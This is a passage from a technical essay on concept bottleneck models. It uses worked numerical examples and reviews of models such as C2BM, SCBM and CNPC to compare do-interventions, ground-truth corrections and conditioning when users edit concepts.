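A neural network will give an output even for a combination of concept values it has never encountered, and that output depends on how the network extrapolates. In one of the CCW-Net experiments, the model flies an aircraft that follows another, using the concepts "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". At any time, exactly one of the two pursuit concepts is true, and so is exactly one of "climb" and "dive". If "dive" is switched on while "climb" is left on, the network still gives a pitch and roll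 command, but that command reflects only the network and doesn't correspond to any pilot's behaviour. Setting "climb" to 0 and "dive" to 1 together would at least describe a possible manoeuvre.

### Changing the picture instead of the concept

All of these do-interventions act on a value inside the model, whereas the method in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* edits the picture and reruns the classifier. It treats concepts as causes of the image. Given concepts C₀, …, Cₖ and random variation ε, a process g produces the image I = g(C₀, …, Cₖ, ε), and the classifier f produces the output f(I). The causal concept effect of C₀ is

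CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

where E_g is the average over the images that g produces. The do-operation sets C₀ and leaves the other concepts as they were. This assumes that one can change a concept alone, which the paper notes may fail when concepts exclude one another.

The paper tests the measure on pictures of a single bar, which a network classifies as horizontal or vertical. In the training set, 90% of the horizontal bars are red and 90% of the vertical ones are green. Recolouring each test bar while keeping everything else the same didn't change the network's outputs. The effect of colour was therefore zero, meaning the network didn't use colour despite its strong correlation with the bar's orientation. TCAV, an older method that finds directions in a network's internal activity that match a concept, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

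For a CBM, one can measure both the effect of forcing the concept's value and the effect of changing the picture, and they need not agree. Take a yes-or-no concept, and let Δ be the change in output when someone switches its value in the model from 0 to 1. Suppose the encoder outputs 1 for a share a of the pictures with the concept added and for a share b of the pictures with it removed. If the edit changes no other predicted concept, and Δ is the same for every picture, the effect of changing the picture is

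(a − b) × Δ

With a perfect encoder, a = 1 and b = 0, and the two effects are equal. With Δ = 0.40, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, changing the picture has an effect of 0.28. In the robot benchmark, the encoder detects knees no better than chance, so a and b are about equal. Redrawing the knees would therefore have almost no effect on the prediction on average, even though forcing the "knees" value can change it considerably.

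Changing the picture can also have a larger effect than forcing the value. If painting a wing red makes the encoder raise its value for "red breast" too, and that adds 0.15 to the output, the total in the example is 0.43. With leakage, an edited picture can also affect the output by changing a concept's vector or the unlabelled neurons beside it. Forcing the value therefore shows how the task predictor uses a concept, while changing the picture shows how the whole system responds to the property.

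Producing the edited picture is difficult. The CaCE paper can recolour a bar exactly, but it has no exact way to turn a male doctor into a female doctor with the same clothes and posture. It also can't rely on the adjustment formula, because nobody can list every factor that links a concept to other parts of a natural photograph. Instead, it uses a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to generate images from random numbers, and gives it the same random numbers twice with different concept values. This network learns from the same confounded data as the classifier. If most bicycles in the photographs appear near cars, it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle, and the measured effect of "bicycle" would then include the effect of "car". According to the CaCE paper, this approach should reduce confounding but probably won't remove it.

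*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* differs in what happens to the other concepts. CaCE leaves them unchanged, whereas this framework's causal model lets a forced concept change its descendants before the generator draws the new image. It then measures the *probability of sufficiency*:

P(Ŷ = 1 after do(C = 1), given that C = 0 and Ŷ = 0)

This is the probability that adding the concept would change the answer to "yes", among cases that lack the concept and get the answer "no". For example, if the classifier calls 100 people without a certain attribute "not attractive", and adding the attribute would change that answer for 30 of them, the probability is 0.3.

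The answer depends on assumptions about the world, even though the question is only about the classifier, whose workings are fully known. The framework requires that the arrows between concepts are correct and that the concepts' background terms are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. If the designers don't know the equations, the framework can be used to compute a range of probabilities across every set of equations that fits the data, instead of a single probability.

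The framework also distinguishes the classifier's prediction ŷ from the true attribute y. The image always causes the prediction but rarely causes the attribute. For example, painting the bone spur out of a knee X-ray may lower the model's grade, but it won't change the patient's pain.

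## When the two operations agree and when they differ

Researchers disagree about whether a ground-truth intervention is a kind of do-intervention. Dominici and colleagues list the two separately, the first from concept bottleneck models and the second from causal models. De Felice and colleagues, whose team shares two members with theirs, write in a footnote that one can see a ground-truth intervention as a special case of a do-intervention, in which the chosen value is the true one.

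Dominici and colleagues use the same notation for both operations. When they train a Causal CGM, they replace v′, the first copy of the variables, with the annotated values v, and write this step as do(v′ = v). They expect this step to make the model respond well to do-interventions later, although training inserts only true values.

In the PyC software library, the two operations share most of their code. PyTorch Concepts' *Intervention Strategies and Context Manager* documents a ground-truth intervention as do(C = c_true) and a do-intervention as do(C = constant). Both use a mask to select predictions and replace them with target values. The constants can differ between inputs, according to PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.DoIntervention*. A user could therefore pass the annotated values to the do-intervention and get the same output as from the ground-truth intervention.

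Both operations replace one number with another, and the model recomputes whatever depends on it. In this arithmetic sense, a ground-truth intervention is a special case of a do-intervention. But a true value is also evidence, which the special-case reading leaves out.

*Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* illustrates the difference with two premises: my neighbour's roof gets wet whenever mine does, and if I hose my roof, it will get wet. Taken literally, they imply that hosing my roof wets my neighbour's. This is wrong because a roof I wet myself is not evidence of rain. A correction resembles finding the roof wet, and a do-intervention resembles hosing it.

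De Felice and colleagues draw this distinction in an appendix, where they separate "what is Y if I observe X = x?" from "what is Y if I do X = x?" A radiologist who reports a bone spur has observed something, so her correction belongs with the first question, but they place it with the second in a footnote.

### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A model uses a chest X-ray to estimate two concepts, S (smoker) and B (bronchitis), and predicts Y (shortness of breath) from them. Smoking causes bronchitis, and both cause shortness of breath, so the arrows run from S to B, from S to Y and from B to Y. No hidden variable influences more than one of S, B and Y.

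For one patient's X-ray, the model estimates P(S = 1) = 0.3. The probability of bronchitis is 0.6 if the patient smokes and 0.2 if not. This gives four possible combinations:

| S | B | Probability of the combination | P(Y = 1 given S and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.1 |

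The overall probability of bronchitis is 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32. Before any intervention, the probability of shortness of breath is 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.4 + 0.56 × 0.1 ≈ 0.33.

Now set bronchitis to 1 in three ways:

- *Overwriting* changes B and leaves S at its predicted probability of 0.3. The result is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55.
- *do(B = 1)* deletes the arrow from S to B and recomputes B's descendants. S is not one of them, so it stays at 0.3 and the result is again 0.55.
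- *Conditioning* keeps only the combinations with B = 1. Smokers make up 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56 of these, so the result is 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.4 ≈ 0.68.

Next, set smoker to 1:

- *Overwriting* leaves B at 0.32, which gives 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.68 × 0.5 ≈ 0.63.
- *do(S = 1)* has no arrows to delete, but B is a descendant of S, so its probability rises to 0.6. The result is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.
- *Conditioning* keeps only the smokers, 60% of whom have bronchitis, which also gives 0.74.

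| Edit | Overwriting | Do-intervention | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| S = 1 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A standard CBM overwrites the concept's predicted value and leaves the other concepts unchanged. Its answer of 0.55 is right if a doctor sets bronchitis to 1 as a supposition, but too low if she has diagnosed bronchitis, because the diagnosis also makes it more likely that the patient smokes. For smoking, overwriting gives the wrong answer whether she supposes that the patient smokes or knows it, because it leaves out the extra risk of bronchitis.

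These gaps matter when estimating how much a concept contributes to the outcome. Forcing bronchitis to 0 gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22, so the effect of bronchitis is 0.55 − 0.22 = 0.33. Conditioning gives a difference of 0.68 − 0.17 = 0.51, which is 18 percentage points higher because people with bronchitis are more often smokers. Overwriting underestimates the effect of smoking, giving 0.43 instead of 0.58, because it leaves out the part of the effect that passes through bronchitis.

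Rounding can widen the gap between the two operations' predictions. Suppose the model rounds each concept to 0 or 1 before it predicts the label, and someone sets bronchitis to 1. Overwriting leaves smoker at 0.3, which rounds to 0, so the model predicts 0.4. Conditioning raises smoker to 0.56, which rounds to 1, so the model predicts 0.9.

A standard CBM has only one operation because it treats the concepts as independent given the input. If they were independent here, the probability of bronchitis would be 0.32 for both smokers and non-smokers. Learning that the patient has bronchitis would leave the smoking estimate at 0.3, and making the patient a smoker would leave the bronchitis estimate at 0.32. All three operations would then give 0.55 for B = 1 and 0.63 for S = 1, so overwriting is wrong only to the extent that the concepts are dependent given the input.

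### The rule for agreement

Conditioning and the do-intervention agree about smoking but not about bronchitis. The sprinkler example suggested why: they can differ when a cause of the variable also affects the outcome by another route. Pearl's *do-calculus*, a set of three rules for replacing expressions that contain "do" with ordinary conditional probabilities, makes this precise. The second rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it in *The do-calculus*, covers the exchange of actions and observations. With a single do-intervention, it is

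P(Y | do(C = c), W) = P(Y | C = c, W)

where W is whatever else we already know. The exchange is valid if, after we delete the arrows out of C, W blocks every path between C and Y. A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. Either of two things blocks it:

- The path contains a variable that we know, and the path's arrows do not both point into that variable.
- The path contains a variable into which both of its arrows point, and we know neither that variable nor any of its descendants.

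If we delete the arrows out of B, the path B ← S → Y remains unblocked, so the two operations can differ. Here they give 0.55 and 0.68. If we delete the arrows out of S, S has no arrows left, so there is no path to block and both operations give 0.74.

Knowing S also blocks the path from B. If a doctor already knows that the patient smokes, setting bronchitis to 1 gives 0.9 under all three operations. More generally, once a user has corrected all the concepts but one, setting the last one gives the same answer under every operation, provided that no hidden variable influences both that concept and the label. The operations therefore differ only when some concepts are left uncorrected, so an experiment that corrects all of them at once can't show which operation a model should use.

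The rule also shows that do(v′ = v) and conditioning on v′ = v give the same training loss in Dominici and colleagues' formula, so their choice of notation does not matter here. The formula holds all the background terms fixed while it sets v′ to the annotated values. In their model, every path from v′ to the outcome through the causes of v′ also passes through those background terms, so fixing them blocks these paths.

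The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an equivalent version of the rule, which some people find more intuitive, that adds a switch to each variable. When the switch is off, the variable gets its value from its usual causes. Otherwise, it takes the value the switch is set to. A doctor who diagnoses bronchitis leaves the switch off, and a user who forces the value turns it on. The two operations agree if, once we know the value of B, learning the switch's position wouldn't change our estimate of Y. In the example it would, because the estimate for B = 1 is 0.68 with the switch off and 0.55 with it on.

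Komnick and colleagues give a stricter condition, that the two operations coincide only if the variable has no parents. This is the right condition if the operations must agree about everything else in the model, including the parents, but it is stricter than necessary for a single outcome. In a garden where it never rains, for example, only the timer controls the sprinkler. The ground is certain to be wet whether we see the sprinkler running or turn it on by hand, even though the sprinkler has a parent. The operations disagree only about the timer, because a running sprinkler shows that the timer is on unless we turned the sprinkler on ourselves.

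A variable with no visible parents can still fail the test. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which players roll two dice but see only the sum and the difference. The difference is zero in one roll out of six. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be zero. But if someone writes "2" on the score sheet whatever the dice show, the chance of a zero difference is still one in six. The unseen dice determine both numbers, and neither number causes the other.

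Knowing more can also make the two operations disagree where they had agreed. Suppose a hospital admits only people who have a broken leg or pneumonia. Broken legs lead to plaster casts, and pneumonia leads to fever. In the general population, a cast is no evidence about fever. But among the hospital's patients, someone without a cast must have pneumonia and so probably has a fever. Removing a patient's cast would still not cause a fever. In the terms of the rule, the arrows from "broken leg" and "pneumonia" both point into "admitted", and knowing that someone is a patient opens the path between them. A model trained only on that hospital's records would learn the link between casts and fever, which is useful for corrections but misleading for do-interventions.

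### Forcing a value that is already true

Forcing bronchitis to 1 gave 0.55, but the right answer for a patient diagnosed with bronchitis is 0.68. A do-intervention can produce 0.68 if the calculation also uses the fact that the patient has bronchitis.

This follows from the *consistency rule*. Write Y_c for the value that Y would have if someone forced C to c. The rule is:

If C = c, then Y_c = Y.

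In a structural causal model, the reason is simple. If the equation for C already gives the value c in a particular case, replacing that equation with the constant c changes nothing, and every later equation gives the same result as before. Applying this to all the cases in which C = c gives

P(Y_c = 1 | C = c) = P(Y = 1 | C = c)

The left side describes a do-intervention on people who already have the value, and the right side is ordinary conditioning. In the dice game, writing "2" on the score sheet after a roll that totaled 2 changes nothing, and the difference is certainly zero.

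The same do-intervention therefore gives different answers depending on what we know about the patient:

| What we know about the patient | P(S = 1) | P(Y = 1) after forcing B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Has bronchitis | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Nothing beyond the X-ray | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Does not have bronchitis | 0.18 | 0.49 |

For the last row, smokers make up 0.12 / 0.68 ≈ 0.18 of the patients without bronchitis, so the value is 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.4 ≈ 0.49. This is a counterfactual because it describes what would happen to a patient without bronchitis if he had it. The middle row is the average of the other two, weighted by the shares of patients with and without bronchitis: 0.32 × 0.68 + 0.68 × 0.49 ≈ 0.55.

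A ground-truth intervention thus combines a do-intervention to the true value with the knowledge that the value is true. The notation do(C = c_true) expresses only the do-intervention. A program that implements the notation literally will output 0.55 for a patient with diagnosed bronchitis, and the doctor will have no sign that the model did not use part of her diagnosis.

This affects which corrections seem worthwhile. Dominici and colleagues point out that to improve the prediction of one variable, a user need only correct its ancestors, because other corrections will not affect it. That is true of a Causal CGM, which passes a correction only to descendants. But a diagnosis of bronchitis, for example, should raise the probability of smoking from 0.30 to 0.56, and a Causal CGM would leave it at 0.30.

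The last row of the table gives a single number because we know only that the patient has no bronchitis. If we also know that he isn't short of breath, the probability that he smokes falls to 0.06 / 0.564 ≈ 0.11. We then need to know what share of patients without symptoms would develop them if they had bronchitis. The four probabilities for Y only limit this share to between 80% and 100% among smokers and between 33% and 44% among non-smokers, so the counterfactual probability lies between 0.38 and 0.50. Narrowing it further would require the equation for Y, including its background term.

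### The patient's bronchitis and the model's estimate

De Felice and colleagues' footnote can be defended by separating two variables that share a name. B is whether the patient has bronchitis, and B̂ is the model's estimate of it. If a doctor's diagnosis is used to correct B̂ from 0.32 to 1, the correction is a full do-intervention on B̂ because it overrides the encoder. It doesn't change B, since the patient had bronchitis all along. The footnote describes what happens to the estimate, but the diagnosis is also evidence about whether the patient has bronchitis.

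The consistency rule also applies to B̂, so overwriting an estimate with exactly the value it already has can't change the output. The concept embedding model in the robot benchmark lost accuracy when researchers overwrote its concepts with its own predictions, but they had rounded those predictions first, which changed the task predictor's input.

Epidemiologists have argued over a similar problem with medical treatments, which can come in several versions. Cole and Frangakis, and separately VanderWeele, concluded that the consistency rule is an assumption that excludes side effects of the treatment on the outcome. *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* argues instead that the rule is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and holds even when different versions have side effects. On this view, researchers should represent those side effects in the causal model without changing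 the rule. For a concept-based model, the variable should therefore be the number or vector that the task predictor receives. A label such as "bronchitis: true" is too coarse because it covers many different values.

### When a do-intervention overrides a correction

Dominici and colleagues note that a do-intervention can override an earlier correction. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient neither smokes nor has bronchitis, and corrects both concepts to 0. She then runs do(S = 1) to see what the model would predict if he smoked. Bronchitis is a descendant of smoking, so the model recomputes it and replaces her 0 with a probability of 0.6. The prediction for shortness of breath becomes 0.74.

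It is reasonable for the model to drop her value for bronchitis, because she observed it when he was a non-smoker and he might have developed bronchitis if he had smoked. Keeping bronchitis at 0 would instead give 0.5, the probability of shortness of breath if he smoked but still had no bronchitis. She can compute that probability by forcing both values with do(S = 1, B = 0).

However, the calculation of 0.74 doesn't use what we learn about this patient from the correction. Suppose each person has a fixed resistance to bronchitis, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Non-smokers get bronchitis if their resistance is below 0.2, and smokers get it if theirs is below 0.6. These thresholds reproduce the probabilities in the example. Since this patient doesn't smoke and has no bronchitis, his resistance must lie between 0.2 and 1. Smoking would give him bronchitis if it lies between 0.2 and 0.6, which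 is half of that range. His probability of shortness of breath if he smoked is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

A full counterfactual calculation captures this in its abduction step. Dominici and colleagues describe that step as finding background terms consistent with the observed values, but their formula computes the terms from the input alone. A correction adds information that the encoder did not extract from the input, and the formula does not use it. When the do-intervention recomputes bronchitis, it discards the doctor's observation.

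The order of the two operations also matters. If she runs do(S = 1) first and then corrects bronchitis to 0, the model combines a hypothetical smoker with a fact about a non-smoker and outputs 0.5. Only corrections to descendants of the intervened concept can cause this problem. A correction to smoking would still hold after do(B = 1), because smoking is an ancestor of bronchitis.

### What recorded data can score

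The Causal CGM and C2BM papers both score corrections by accuracy and do-interventions by the causal concept effect. Accuracy requires recorded answers, whereas the causal concept effect compares the model's outputs with one another.

The consistency rule explains why recorded labels are enough for corrections. Each record contains an input, its true concepts and its label. After a user sets a concept to its true value, the right answer is what actually happened, which is the recorded label.

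Imagine 1,000 patients for whom the model makes the same estimates as in the example, and suppose those estimates are accurate. Of these, 320 have bronchitis, and 218 of those with bronchitis are short of breath. A model that conditions on the diagnosis predicts 0.68 for each patient with bronchitis, with a mean squared error of 0.217. A model that treats the diagnosis as a do-intervention predicts 0.55, with an error of 0.234. Scoring corrections against recorded labels therefore favours conditioning. If ground-truth interventions were only a special case of do-interventions, 0.55 should have been the better prediction.

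The other 680 patients have no bronchitis, and 116 of them are short of breath. Forcing bronchitis to 1 for all 680 would make about 332 of them short of breath, so the right prediction is 0.49. But the records still show only 116 short of breath, so scoring against the recorded labels favors a model that ignores the edit and keeps predicting 0.17. Its mean squared error is 0.141, compared with 0.242 for the right prediction.

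Collecting more records would not solve the problem, because the records would also fit a model in which the arrow runs from B to S. In that model, conditioning would still give 0.68 for bronchitis and 0.74 for smoking, but do(B = 1) would give 0.68 instead of 0.55, and do(S = 1) would give 0.63 instead of 0.74. No score calculated from these records could show which pair of do-answers is right.

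Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data don't determine the answers to interventional questions, and interventional data don't determine the answers to counterfactual ones. Answering these questions from such data therefore requires causal assumptions.

Scoring a do-intervention to an untrue value therefore requires more than ordinary records. With synthetic data, researchers know the equations and can run them with the forced value. With real patients, they can run an experiment if changing the concept is possible and ethical. Otherwise they have to assume a causal graph. In the example, a researcher confident that smoking is the only common cause can use the adjustment formula. This gives the correct average of 0.55, but the score is reliable only if the assumed graph is right.

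## How a correction changes the other concepts

When a doctor tells a model that a patient has bronchitis, the model could also revise its estimate of the probability that the patient smokes. In the worked example, that estimate should rise from 0.30 to 0.56. A standard CBM, which only overwrites the corrected concept, leaves it at 0.30.

Overwriting a concept can't make any other concept prediction worse, and the doctor knows exactly what changed. But she has to correct every related concept herself. Several newer models revise the other concepts automatically. Some revise every concept that is correlated with the corrected one, while others revise only the concepts that it causes.

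### Revising whatever is correlated

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a yellow warbler. If the model misses "primary colour: yellow" and a user corrects it, it is then more likely that the bird's crown is yellow too.

Their *stochastic CBM* (SCBM) treats the concept logits η as uncertain. For each image, a network computes a mean μ for every logit and a *covariance matrix* Σ, which measures how strongly each pair of logits rises and falls together. These define a multivariate normal distribution. Let S be the corrected concepts and T the rest. If a correction moves the logits of S to η′, the logits of T follow the standard conditional formula:

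new mean of T = μ_T + Σ_TS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′ − μ_S)

new covariance of T = Σ_TT − Σ_TS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_ST

Suppose the logit for "primary colour: yellow" has mean −1 and variance 4, the logit for "yellow crown" has mean −0.5, and their covariance is 3. Each unit added to the first logit then adds 3/4 of a unit to the second.

The formula needs a value for η′, but the user has only entered "true". Koh and colleagues' percentile rule can lower the logit of a concept that the user has just confirmed. If the model already gives "yellow" a logit of 4 and the 95th percentile is 3, entering "true" lowers that logit by 1 and the crown's by 0.75. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore require the corrected logit to move toward the user's answer and to stay inside a confidence region around the prediction. Within those limits, they choose the value that makes the user's answer most probable.

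For a single concept and a 95% region, this means the logit moves by 1.96 standard deviations. In the example, the logit for "yellow" rises by 3.92 and the crown's logit rises from −0.5 to 2.44, which raises the crown's probability from 38% to about 92%. The task predictor receives an exact 1 for the corrected concept and zeros and ones for the others, drawn at random according to their new probabilities.

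This update is stronger than ordinary conditioning. Many moderate logits are compatible with a yellow bird, so learning only that the concept is true would raise its logit by about 1.6 on average, and the crown's logit would reach about 0.7. The size of the update therefore depends on the chosen confidence level as well as on the data.

A designer can also use one covariance matrix for all images. A single matrix is easier to inspect, but it assumes that the links between concepts are the same in every image. Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend a separate matrix for each image by default. They report that corrections helped SCBMs more than they helped related models on synthetic data and photographs, and that SCBMs did especially well when users corrected the most uncertain concepts first.

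### Updating the information that has no name

If the concept set is incomplete, a model may carry the missing information in unlabelled residual variables, which most designs leave unchanged after a correction. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, from October 2026, includes them in the same normal distribution. With c for the concepts and r for the residuals, correcting all the concepts moves the mean of the residual logits to

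μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (η′_c − μ_c)

Training also includes a penalty, computed with the updated residuals, for wrong answers after a full correction. The experiments use 20 residual variables and keep only 22 of 112 concepts for the birds and 9 of 85 for a set of animal photographs.

This update could in principle prevent the harm in Verghese and colleagues' example, where the residual records whether a missing factor differs from the predicted concept. When a user flips the concept, the residual should flip too. The two are positively correlated if the missing factor is 0 and negatively correlated if it is 1. The residual model computes a covariance matrix for each image, so it can represent both cases. In a single matrix for all images, the positive and negative correlations would cancel out.

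The residual model goes back to using percentiles to choose the corrected logit, so confirming a prediction that is already above the 95th percentile will again push the related variables in the wrong direction.

### Learning the update from examples

In *concept realignment*, Singhi and colleagues left the original CBM unchanged and added a small network that revises the concept list after a user edits it. They trained the network on simulated corrections, with the annotated concepts as its targets. They found that users then needed fewer corrections to reach a given accuracy.

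The network learns to approximate conditioning without a causal graph or a normal distribution. Its error is lowest when its output for "smoker" equals the share of smokers among training cases with the same edited list. If bronchitis and smoking are correlated in the data, correcting either one changes the estimate of the other, regardless of which is the cause.

### Revising only the effects

In C2BM, correcting a concept changes only the concepts downstream of it in the causal graph. Some related models also have links between concepts built into their structure. The Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner (H-CMR) learns a graph without loops and uses logic rules to predict each concept from its parents. In CREAM, the model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, the designer specifies how concepts relate to one another and to the label.

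De Felice and colleagues tested C2BM by correcting concepts one level at a time from the top of the graph, and measuring accuracy on the variables below, including the label. C2BM's accuracy improved more with fewer corrections than that of a standard CBM, a concept embedding model or an SCBM. They attribute the lead over the CBM and the concept embedding model to the propagation of corrections, and the lead over the SCBM to C2BM not altering concepts through spurious correlations.

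C2BM's advantage is mainly in the intermediate concepts. In the reported experiments, correcting single concepts improved label predictions by similar amounts across models, but C2BM was the only model whose intermediate concepts improved when other concepts were corrected. That is surprising for the SCBM, which was designed to make such improvements. The experiments used the SCBM version with one covariance matrix for all inputs, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

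Restricting updates to effects also discards some useful evidence. In the Asia network, tuberculosis or lung cancer causes both an abnormal X-ray and shortness of breath. C2BM drops the concept "X-ray anomalies" when it predicts shortness of breath, because X-ray anomalies aren't an ancestor of the label. A doctor therefore can't enter an abnormal X-ray, even though it makes lung disease, and so shortness of breath, more likely.

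### Treating a correction as a do-intervention

Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, define a correction as a do-intervention that sets a concept to its true value. They then work out what the model should predict for this input. Write A for the full set of concepts and P_do for probabilities after the intervention. If the concepts contain everything the image reveals about the label, then

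P_do(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | A = a) × P_do(A = a | X)

The first factor is the ordinary link from concepts to label, which the intervention doesn't change. The second is the difficult one. A CBM's encoder estimates P(A | X) from ordinary images, but the formula needs the probabilities of the concepts given an image from a world in which someone has forced one of them. Bayes' rule makes the problem visible:

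P_do(A | X) ∝ P_do(A) × P_do(X | A)

The image may depend on the changed concept. An X-ray would look different if someone had given the patient bronchitis, so computing the last term requires a model of images taken after the intervention.

In one case, the answer is still within reach. If the concepts are the only causes of the image, forcing one of them doesn't change how concepts produce images, and

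P_do(A | X) ∝ [P_do(A) / P(A)] × P(A | X)

Suppose the whole population has the same rates as the patient in the worked example, so 18% are smokers with bronchitis and 14% are non-smokers with bronchitis. After do(B = 1), these shares become 30% and 70%. The ratio in brackets is therefore 0.30/0.18 for smokers and 0.70/0.14 for non-smokers. Multiplying the patient's own 0.18 and 0.14 by these ratios gives 0.30 and 0.70, which removes the evidence that bronchitis normally gives about smoking.

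With real images, this shortcut can fail in two ways. First, a hidden factor may influence both a concept and the image. For example, age may raise the risk of bronchitis and also show in the bones. Intervening on bronchitis makes it independent of age, so the usual association between bronchitis and old-looking bones disappears. Second, the image may cause the concept, as when annotators look at a photograph and label the face "attractive". Training an image generator on images from after the intervention would help, but Chen and Zhao point out that nobody has such images, and that many powerful generators can produce images without giving their probabilities.

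### Combining the image with the graph

Their model, the *causal neural probabilistic circuit* (CNPC), approximates the missing term by combining two distributions that it can compute. One comes from an ordinary neural encoder, with the corrected concept fixed at its true value. It uses the image but doesn't pass the correction on to other concepts. The other is P_do(A) from the causal graph, which passes the correction on but ignores the image. CNPC multiplies them:

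P̃(A | X) ∝ P_image(A | X)^(1−α) × P_graph(A)^α

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the graph. With α = 0, the model only overwrites the corrected concepts. With α = 1, it estimates the uncorrected concepts without using the image.

The graph's part comes from a *probabilistic circuit*, a network of additions and multiplications that computes exact probabilities. Chen and Zhao build it from a given causal graph and fit its numbers to the annotated data. In the smoking example, the circuit multiplies the probability of smoking by the probability of bronchitis given smoking. Conditioning on bronchitis rescales these products and gives a smoking probability of 0.56. To compute do(B = 1), the circuit first replaces both bronchitis probabilities with 1, which leaves the smoking probability at 0.30. The same circuit can therefore compute both results with almost the same amount of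 computation.

The next table shows how each rule affects the other concept in the worked example. The CNPC values are for α = 0.5 and a population in which 20% of people smoke and the risks of bronchitis are the same as before.

| Rule | P(smoker) after correcting bronchitis to 1 | P(bronchitis) after correcting smoker to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Conditioning | 0.56 | 0.60 |
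| Descendants only | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| CNPC | 0.25 | 0.46 |

When the doctor corrects smoking, CNPC's estimate for bronchitis is between the estimate from the image (0.32) and the one from the graph (0.60). When she corrects bronchitis, the estimate for smoking drops from 0.30 to 0.25, although bronchitis is evidence of smoking. This happens because CNPC estimates the concepts from the image alone until the first correction, which brings in the graph. The graph pulls the estimate for every uncorrected concept towards that concept's rate in the population, even if the concept has no connection with the corrected one.

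Chen and Zhao also prove an upper bound on CNPC's expected error. The bound consists of the encoder's error weighted by 1 − α, the graph's error weighted by α, and the error in predicting the label from the concepts. It is lower than the bound for plain overwriting if the graph's distribution is closer to the truth than the encoder's. A lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, so they say only that CNPC might do better then.

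### Results on five datasets

Chen and Zhao compared CNPC with five other models, including an SCBM and C2BM. Their datasets include the Asia and Sachs networks. In MNISTAdd, each image shows two handwritten digits and the label is their sum. The first digit is random, and the second is the next digit up 80% of the time, with 0 following 9. A coloured version of MNISTAdd adds a link between digit and colour that reverses in the test images. For CelebA, they used five facial attributes, with a separate label for each of the 32 combinations.

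The models performed similarly on test images that resembled the training images. CNPC was the most accurate on MNISTAdd for every number of corrections and slightly ahead on Asia and Sachs, while C2BM was slightly ahead on CelebA. In the three settings where different values of α were tested, accuracy peaked at 0.3, so some use of the graph helped even when the encoder was reliable.

The differences were much larger on altered images. Turning the test images upside down reduced average concept accuracy from over 92% to below 20% on MNISTAdd, and from over 85% to about 50% on CelebA. On these upside-down images, CNPC led the second-best model by 23% on MNISTAdd after one correction, and by 24% on CelebA after two. It was also the most accurate after corrections when the researchers made small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels, and when they reversed the colours. They left the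 SCBM out of the test with misleading pixels because its random sampling is incompatible with the method that generates them.

In the CNPC experiments, α is 0.9 for altered images. If a user corrects the first digit to 3 in MNISTAdd, the graph gives the second digit an 80% chance of being 4 and about a 2.2% chance of being any particular other digit, a ratio of 36 to 1. With α = 0.9, the encoder can outweigh the graph only if it assigns another digit about 36⁹, or a hundred trillion, times the probability it assigns to 4. CNPC therefore outputs 3 + 4 = 7 in nearly every case, whatever the image shows, and its accuracy should be close to 80%, the rate at which the pattern holds.

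This is a sensible strategy when the image is unreadable. On the upside-down images, accuracy kept rising as α increased to 1, so the best setting was to ignore the image for the uncorrected concepts. C2BM also had a graph, but it computes the weights on the arrows from the image, so upside-down digits could corrupt its links between concepts as well as its concept predictions. This may explain part of the gap. The large gains on altered images show the value of links that don't depend on the image. They are weaker evidence for treating a correction as a do-intervention, since a circuit that conditioned on the correction would have the same advantage.

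Someone also has to choose α before knowing whether an image is unusual. Chen and Zhao suggest linking α to a detector of unfamiliar inputs, so that the graph gets more weight when the encoder is likely to fail, but they leave this for future work.

### Is a correlation good evidence?

De Felice and colleagues object that an SCBM can change a concept because of a spurious correlation. If two concepts occur together in the training data without a causal link between them, correcting one will change the other. C2BM avoids this by removing the spurious link.

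When a user corrects one concept, though, a correlation that isn't causal can still be informative about the others. A yellow body doesn't cause a yellow crown, but a bird with one is more likely to have the other, because both depend on its species. A user who corrects the body colour to yellow would therefore want the estimated probability of a yellow crown to rise. In a graph with no arrow between the two colours, an update restricted to effects would leave that probability unchanged. Adding the species as a common cause wouldn't help, because such an update doesn't change the causes of the corrected concept.

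The bird data fit the causal models especially poorly because the label is the species. CNPC assumes that no concept is an effect of the label, but a bird's species determines its colours. De Felice and colleagues tested C2BM on a modified bird dataset with a different label, "survival". They computed it by fixed rules from three other invented concepts: camouflage, flight adaptation and hunting ability, so the causal arrows in that dataset run from concepts to label.

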